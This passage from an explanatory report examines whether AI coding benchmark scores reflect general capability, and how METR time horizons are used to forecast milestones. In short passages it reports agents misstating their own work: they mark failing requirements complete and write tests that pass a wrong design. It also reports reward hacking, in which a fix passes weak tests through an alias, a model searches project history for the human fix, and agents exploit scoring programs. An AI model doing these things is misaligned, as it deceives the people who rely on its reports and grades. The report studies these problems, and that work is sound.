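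| SWE-CoWork | Requirements held by colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Whole assignment completed | 7.9% |

An agent completes an assignment only if it gets every part right. With an independent 63% chance on each of six parts, it would complete about 6% of its assignments (0.63⁶). So an agent could do well over half the work in SWE-CoWork and still complete almost none of the assignments, simply because they have many parts.

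One of Xuan's experiments shows that this isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points. With a 79% chance of passing each of six parts, it should have completed about 24% of the assignments, or roughly 25 of the 101. But its completion rate didn't change, so the extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else still failed.

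That remaining failure could come from a requirement that was particularly hard or that the agent lost track of among the others, or from a faulty test. If most assignments contained one test that rejected correct solutions, better information would raise the share of tests passed without raising the share of assignments completed. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, so SWE-CoWork's private tests should be independently audited before anyone relies heavily on the 8% figure.

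In ExpertCrowd-SWE, by contrast, failures cluster in certain attempts. The median task has ten graded criteria. An agent with an independent 67% chance of meeting each one would earn full credit less than 2% of the time, but Opus 5.5 did so in 26.6% of its attempts. This comparison is rough because the criteria have different weights, but it suggests that Opus 5.5 often either completed a task or scored well below its average.

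Whether partial or complete success matters more depends on the work. If an agent updates a program that sends data but not the one that receives it, the result may be worse than no change. But if it builds most of a feature and an engineer can quickly see what is missing, the draft may save time. SWE-CoWork's 63% and 8% both accurately describe the same work, but the 8% is closer to what a company would need to know before leaving an agent unsupervised.

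### Missing information or missing skill?

Agents sometimes fail because they lack information they need, and such failures are weak evidence about their ability to program. Missing information probably explains most of RealSWE's 8-point loss on bug fixes, since the models solved more of the same tasks when given the correct behaviour. Better instructions or a single question to the user might recover much of that loss.

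In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests, compared with about 21% when it had complete requirements. So missing information accounts for a little under half of the failed tests. But the agent was supposed to get that information from its colleagues, who had it. An engineer who forgot to follow up on an answer a colleague had promised would be failing at part of the job, even if the code matched everything they had been told.

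Lordwind concludes from the same experiment that agents understand the tasks but can't do them. That goes too far for an agent that passes nearly 80% of the tests when it has the requirements. The unchanged completion rate shows only that it seldom gets everything right.

WideSWE provides clearer evidence of missing skill, because the agent had access to all the relevant repositories. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to pass details of an error from one program to another in a structured form. It made both programs use a plain string instead, then wrote tests that passed because they also used strings. More information about where to work wouldn't have fixed this, since the agent had already edited the right code in both programs.

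Benchmark designers find it hard to test how agents handle missing information and still grade fairly. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* criticises other benchmarks for removing vague issues, which real developers have to deal with. But SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements to its own tasks, because an automatic test can't fairly reject a solution for missing something that nobody mentioned. SWE-CoWork avoids this problem by giving the agent simulated colleagues to ask, though real colleagues might be less patient with questions or quicker to volunteer what the agent has overlooked.

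Better instructions also won't help if an agent misjudges its own work. In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. Unless the tests were wrong, someone who received such a report would have to check every item to find the ones that didn't work.

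## Does coding performance track general capability?

Coding scores track general capability fairly well among models whose developers train them for many kinds of work, but poorly among models trained mainly to fix GitHub issues. Models that do well at coding usually do well at maths, science questions and puzzles too. This might be because one underlying ability improves all these skills or because AI companies work on them all at once, and the scores would look much the same either way.

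### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI ranked models on each of 15 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order on two benchmarks, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a maths test. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

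Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose coding and maths were separate skills and every company improved both each year. Models from 2023 would be weak at both and models from 2026 strong at both, so the scores would correlate closely even though progress in coding did nothing for maths.

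### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarises a model's results in a single number. The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is:

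score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, the predicted score is 88%, and if it is −2, the predicted score is 12%. A computer program adjusts C, D and α until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of them have benchmarks in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For the published index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

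A single number for each model's overall capability predicted its scores on most benchmarks well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. SWE-bench Verified was one of the exceptions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

Ho and colleagues also tried to predict METR's time horizons for models they had held back from the fit. Their combined index of overall capability predicted these well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect prediction. SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. Few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a time horizon, so the negative figure could be partly due to chance, but it is still a reason to prefer the combined index to a single coding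 score.

The index has its own weaknesses. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimised them for certain benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because the size of each step on the scale depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A rise in ECI from 130 to 140 may not represent the same gain in useful ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

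### How much does the common factor explain?

The ECI describes each model's capability with a single number. Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how much that number leaves out. It starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

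If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For 15 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, this share is about 75%. Real benchmarks don't all correlate equally, and published estimates vary widely.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. Three other analyses give higher figures: *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

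| Analysis | Data | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least eight scores | about 50% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

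The choice of tests and models probably accounts for much of the spread. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, science and short programs, while Epoch's also include vision, games and computer use. His 19 models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the much stronger o1-preview, so much of his 90% may reflect the difference between old and new models. For comparison, he gives 40–60% as typical of human intelligence tests.

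In Epoch's analysis, every benchmark listed for the first component has a positive weight. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Coding performance therefore follows the general pattern across benchmarks, though performance on the science questions follows it slightly more closely.

Krakauer analysed models from different periods separately to reduce the effect of age. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. This drop would fit a shift towards specialised models, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain a large share of the variation even if their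 scores were random.

### What is left after the common factor

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, doing office work or building factories in a video game, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

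This component was only borderline significant, but a later comparison found a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to recalculate a model's capability from its coding or maths results alone, keeping each benchmark's difficulty fixed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general ECI implied, and worse on maths. Estimating general capability from coding scores alone would therefore overrate Claude models. The maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

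Epoch's post offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and companies can afford to develop them. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch considers companies' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, although even that data might improve a model more broadly.

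In a deep world, forecasters could treat a leap in coding as a sign that AI was about to make gains in other office work, but in a contingent world those gains might come only after companies had collected training data for each kind of work.

### Training a small model to fix issues

Students who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, but a student who crams for a single exam can do well on it without doing well in other subjects. AI developers can similarly optimise a model for one benchmark. Epoch AI notes that many companies do this for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score.

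Snowflake trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,606 bug-fixing tasks from a public collection called R2E-Gym. The model has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and can be trained on a single eight-chip server. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, had scored 62.3% in an ordinary scaffold.

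The two scores come from different scaffolds and slightly different task lists. Snowflake used 483 tasks and a minimal scaffold, averaged four attempts per task, and blocked access to the internet and the project's later history. These controls tend to lower a score, so they don't explain why the small model came so close.

Snowflake's model also improved on SWE-bench Pro, from 25.0% to 38.3%, so its gains extended beyond one set of tasks. But SWE-bench Pro also consists mostly of repairs and changes to existing repositories. Snowflake's announcement gives no results for maths, science or other kinds of programming, so it provides no reason to think the model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in general capability.

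Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, gave similar models a wider range of tests. They compared seven public models that other groups had trained to fix issues, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters, with the model each was trained from. Three of the tests used code from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. In these, a model had to write a missing method (a named piece of code) from its description, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. The last four columns of the table show changes in percentage points.

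| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | 7.0% → 37.2% | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | 7.0% → 38.0% | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 7.0% → 40.2% | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 7.0% → 34.4% | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 1.8% → 19.0% | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
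| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 1.8% → 15.2% | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0% → 42.2% | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of their 28 scores on the other tests fell. Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models directly on each of the Django tasks. All six resulting models improved at the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 results on other tasks got worse.

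Some of these drops may have little to do with programming ability. The seven public models had learned to work with tools over many steps, but the researchers tested them without a scaffold. Two of them, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed because they didn't follow the instructions. Each Django test had only 359 tasks and each model had one attempt, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Six of the seven got slightly better at writing a method from a description, which hints at a little transfer. Even so, gains of 13 to 33 points on one benchmark came with almost no improvement on closely related work.

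The paper argues that developers shouldn't claim better "general coding capability" based on one or two benchmarks. For example, it cites a Qwen announcement that described results on eight coding tasks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". The researchers recommend varied sets of tests for small models, and open-ended projects and studies with human users for leading models.

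The paper says that SWE-bench scores may well reflect real progress, and that general-purpose models usually improve on many benchmarks at once, including some outside coding. Its results don't show that leading models are narrow. If a new model gains 15 points on SWE-bench Verified and also improves on several tests its developer didn't train for, the coding gain is decent evidence of a general one. Without those other results, the gain is evidence only that the model has become better at fixing software issues.

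### Strong coders that failed simple games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games, released in March 2026, that tests whether an AI can learn in an unfamiliar setting. The AI sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one action per turn. It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that each game has at least six levels and avoids words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowledge from training helps as little as possible.

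People solved all 135 games without instructions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, though not every person solved every game. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that the AI failed or that it succeeded using many more actions than a person.

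At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. Anthropic had reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose sharply within six months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Part of the original gap came from the test conditions. All these scores come from the standard harness, ARC Prize's name for a minimal scaffold used for every company's models. It discards a model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores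 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, so those two scores probably come from different sets of games.

Astra scored 99.9% with similar settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on the standard harness.

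Better conditions might have raised the March scores, but they probably wouldn't have closed the gap. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a scaffold people had built for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. So in early 2026 a model could be excellent at fixing GitHub issues and still very poor at learning a simple new game, which is a clear counterexample to treating a coding score as a measure of general ability.

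### Why did the gap narrow?

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public, and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with Opus 5's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

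The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. A company can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful attempts, possibly millions of them. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites Gemini 3, which used the earlier benchmarks' number-to-colour mapping in its reasoning even though the prompt did not include it.

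Coding ability may also have helped directly. Astra's notes during the games resembled a program, with compact symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. An AI that programs well can apply that skill to any problem it can describe in code, which is one way progress in coding could spread to other fields.

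Astra also played efficiently, using fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels with the more generous harness. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is hard to say how much of the progress is general. A stronger test would be a private benchmark of an unfamiliar kind, scored before any developer knew its format. If the best coding models also scored highest on it, that would support the deep explanation of the common factor.

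### Why coding may run ahead

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. This works best with a fast, cheap grader. Snowflake's small model needed 43,520 attempts to reach 62.0%. A person spending ten minutes on each attempt would need about 7,250 hours to grade them, but software tests can do it automatically.

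According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model already contains enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both conditions because the internet has a lot of code and a computer can run the tests.

Several other fields also allow automatic checking:

- Mathematics, when a problem has a definite answer or the proof is in a language that a computer can check.
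- Security contests, where finding a hidden string of text proves that an attack worked.
- Some AI research, such as making a program run faster on a particular chip.
- Puzzles and games with a clear winning condition.

Progress has also been fast in some of these areas. Epoch AI reports that during 2025 the best score rose from 35% to 82% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and from 2% to about 41% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Claude's relative weakness in maths suggests that progress depends on where a company directs its effort as well as on automatic checking.

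Other work is harder to check. *ARC-AGI-3* describes drug discovery as highly automatable, but a laboratory experiment takes far longer than a software test, and a clinical trial can take years. It may never become clear whether a manager made the right decision. Software engineering has the same problem, since a test can show that a function returns the right value but not that the next programmer will understand the code.

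Automatic checks can also reward a model that hasn't solved the problem. Snowflake examined 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual validation and found that 5,351 (30%) accepted a wrong fix. One issue asked developers to rename EnumMeta to EnumType. The tests only checked that the new name existed, so one line making it an alias for the old name passed all 20. In another experiment, Snowflake left each project's later history in the files, where the model could find the human fix. The share of attempts in which the model searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 training steps.

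## How are coding results turned into task lengths and dates?

Forecasters usually convert coding results into a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, and then project when that length will reach a month or a year of human work. They can't do this with a percentage score because it stops at 100%, and scores start low again on the next benchmark. The growth of time horizons is fairly well established for self-contained software tasks, but the horizons of the newest models are not well established. For one leading model, the projected date of a month-long horizon ranges from early 2027 to mid-2029, depending on the growth rate and success rate chosen.

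### Timing people and testing models

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers began with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, including a 56-minute task to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

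Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human times.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, a computer fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks towards 0% on long ones:

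p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the values that make the curve fit the results best. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through both points has a β of 1 and an h, the 50% horizon, of two hours. It predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is half an hour. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

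A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

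### Fitting the trend

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For two models with horizons h₁ and h₂, the doubling time is the time between their releases divided by log₂(h₂/h₁).

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one doubling about every 3.4 months.

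METR fits its line to all the leading models in a period, so the result depends on where the period starts. For 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

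### Why SWE-bench Verified gave a faster trend

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to published scores on SWE-bench Verified, using the time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers. Horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

The likely reason is that the reviewers underestimated how long engineers new to the code would take, especially on the easiest tasks. When only the easy tasks are underestimated, the weaker models' horizons shrink the most, which makes later progress look faster than it was. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, every model's horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

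Suppose an older model can only just complete tasks labelled as five minutes that really take a newcomer 20. A year later, a newer model can only just complete tasks correctly labelled as an hour. The horizon has grown 12-fold according to the labels, doubling every 102 days, but it has only tripled according to the real times, doubling every 230 days.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore recommends treating a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge.

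### How solid is the growth rate?

Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

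The slope could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. METR would then underestimate both the newest models' horizons and the growth rate. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

A doubling of task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 current tasks. They found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

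This weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024, because the leading horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 almost entirely within the easy stretch. It doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, because the 18-fold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 took place above 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

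### Current values and their limits

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
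| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Lee, Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |

METR's 95% confidence interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes to find where its success rate crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ran out. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of them are guesses.

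METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit, and the true figure could be 20 hours or 60.

Because so few tasks are informative, METR's analysis choices affect the results more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR's reviewers also look for cheating, in which the agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task, and decide how to score those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three incompatible figures in June 2026, depending on how it scored the cheating. The tracker had no entry for the model in early September.

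METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

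### Horizons in other fields

A time horizon is specific to a particular kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer. Many benchmarks in these fields have less detailed data than METR's own, so the researchers had to adapt the method, and the results are less certain.

Horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially. In an early version of the comparison, horizons for software, maths contests, science questions and understanding video were roughly similar, while those for operating a computer were about 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

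Epoch AI gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks done with a mouse and keyboard. People took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded on roughly 73% of them, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Those systems could fail at tasks that took people about two minutes, even though their time horizons on software tasks were over an hour. They could also find information in documents that would take most people days to read. The OSWorld score is out of date, but the example shows why a month-long horizon in software wouldn't imply a month-long horizon in office work.

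### From 16 hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, about 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a person does.

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. If the forecaster wants 80% success instead, the starting point is Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, and reaching 167 hours takes about 5.8 doublings. The starting date in the table is April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

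| Doubling time | 50% success: wait | 50% success: date | 80% success: wait | 80% success: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 | 17 months | September 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | around May 2027 | 23 months | March 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months | around April 2028 | 40 months | August 2029 |

The doubling time affects the date most. Changing it from 89 days to seven months delays the date by 14 months at 50% success and 23 months at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by 7 to 17 months. If the starting horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date moves by about four months at the fastest doubling rate and eight at the slowest. The 20% correction from March moves it by two or three months at most.

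A seven-month doubling time would require growth to slow from its recent pace. Horizons have doubled every 3.4 months since o1 based on the central estimate for Opus 4.6, or about every 4.7 months if its true horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval. But these calculations use only two models, and a few months of unusually fast progress could make the doubling time look shorter than it will be over the next two years.

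The table is also based on a constant pace. Kwa and colleagues thought that using AI to automate AI research could quicken the pace and that limits on computing power could slow it. There is already some evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's internal capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. But the index isn't a time horizon, so its growth rate can't simply replace the ones in the table.

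Even 80% is a modest success rate for work that nobody checks. Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Extrapolating the curve behind these figures to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What if the work is messier?

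All of these dates are for tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. He points to differences from such work that METR had listed: the tasks don't involve working with or competing against others, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

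Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If real work follows the same pattern, the extrapolation has roughly the right slope but starts too high. However, a program could score every task in that comparison, so the results are weak evidence about work where people disagree on what counts as success.

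The starting point may be too high, and data from inside AI companies gives some idea of by how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

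In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's at nine minutes. He calculates that projecting from benchmark scores overstates the 80% horizon 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

Part of that gap probably arises because METR's horizons use the times of people new to the code, while a company's estimates presumably reflect staff who know it well. If staff are 5 to 18 times faster, as the maintainers were on METR's pull requests, a 33-fold gap shrinks to roughly two- to sevenfold. The remaining difference would come from messier work and errors in the projection. But the full gap is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how much of its researchers' work an agent can take over. A 33-fold lower starting point means five more doublings, which adds 15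 months at 89 days each or 35 months at seven months each.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has risen much more slowly than the projections. OpenAI's figures support this at 80% success but show faster growth at 50%. In March 2026, its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, which implies that it doubled about every five months until October. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period.

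At five months per doubling, going from 2.2 hours to a working month would take about 31 months, until around May 2029. This estimate is rough because each curve has only two points, and researchers may have given better agents harder tasks. The 80% horizons are even rougher because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation.

For some kinds of work, the method can't give a time horizon or a date, because if an agent never succeeds, its success curve never crosses 50%. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

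## Which coding milestones do forecasts of transformative AI use, and why?

The most detailed forecasts use the point when AI takes over coding at a leading AI company. The forecasters expect automated coding to speed up AI research, and faster research to produce the systems that transform the economy. They predict when this will happen by combining benchmark results with their own estimates of what the benchmarks leave out, and those estimates can move the date by years.

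### Definition, trigger or starting point

A coding score can be part of how a forecast defines general AI. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be announced, and its question requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of short programming exercises, on the first try. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and answer exam questions in many subjects. Once AI systems can solve the APPS problems, further progress in coding doesn't directly affect the answer, which then depends on the other three tests.

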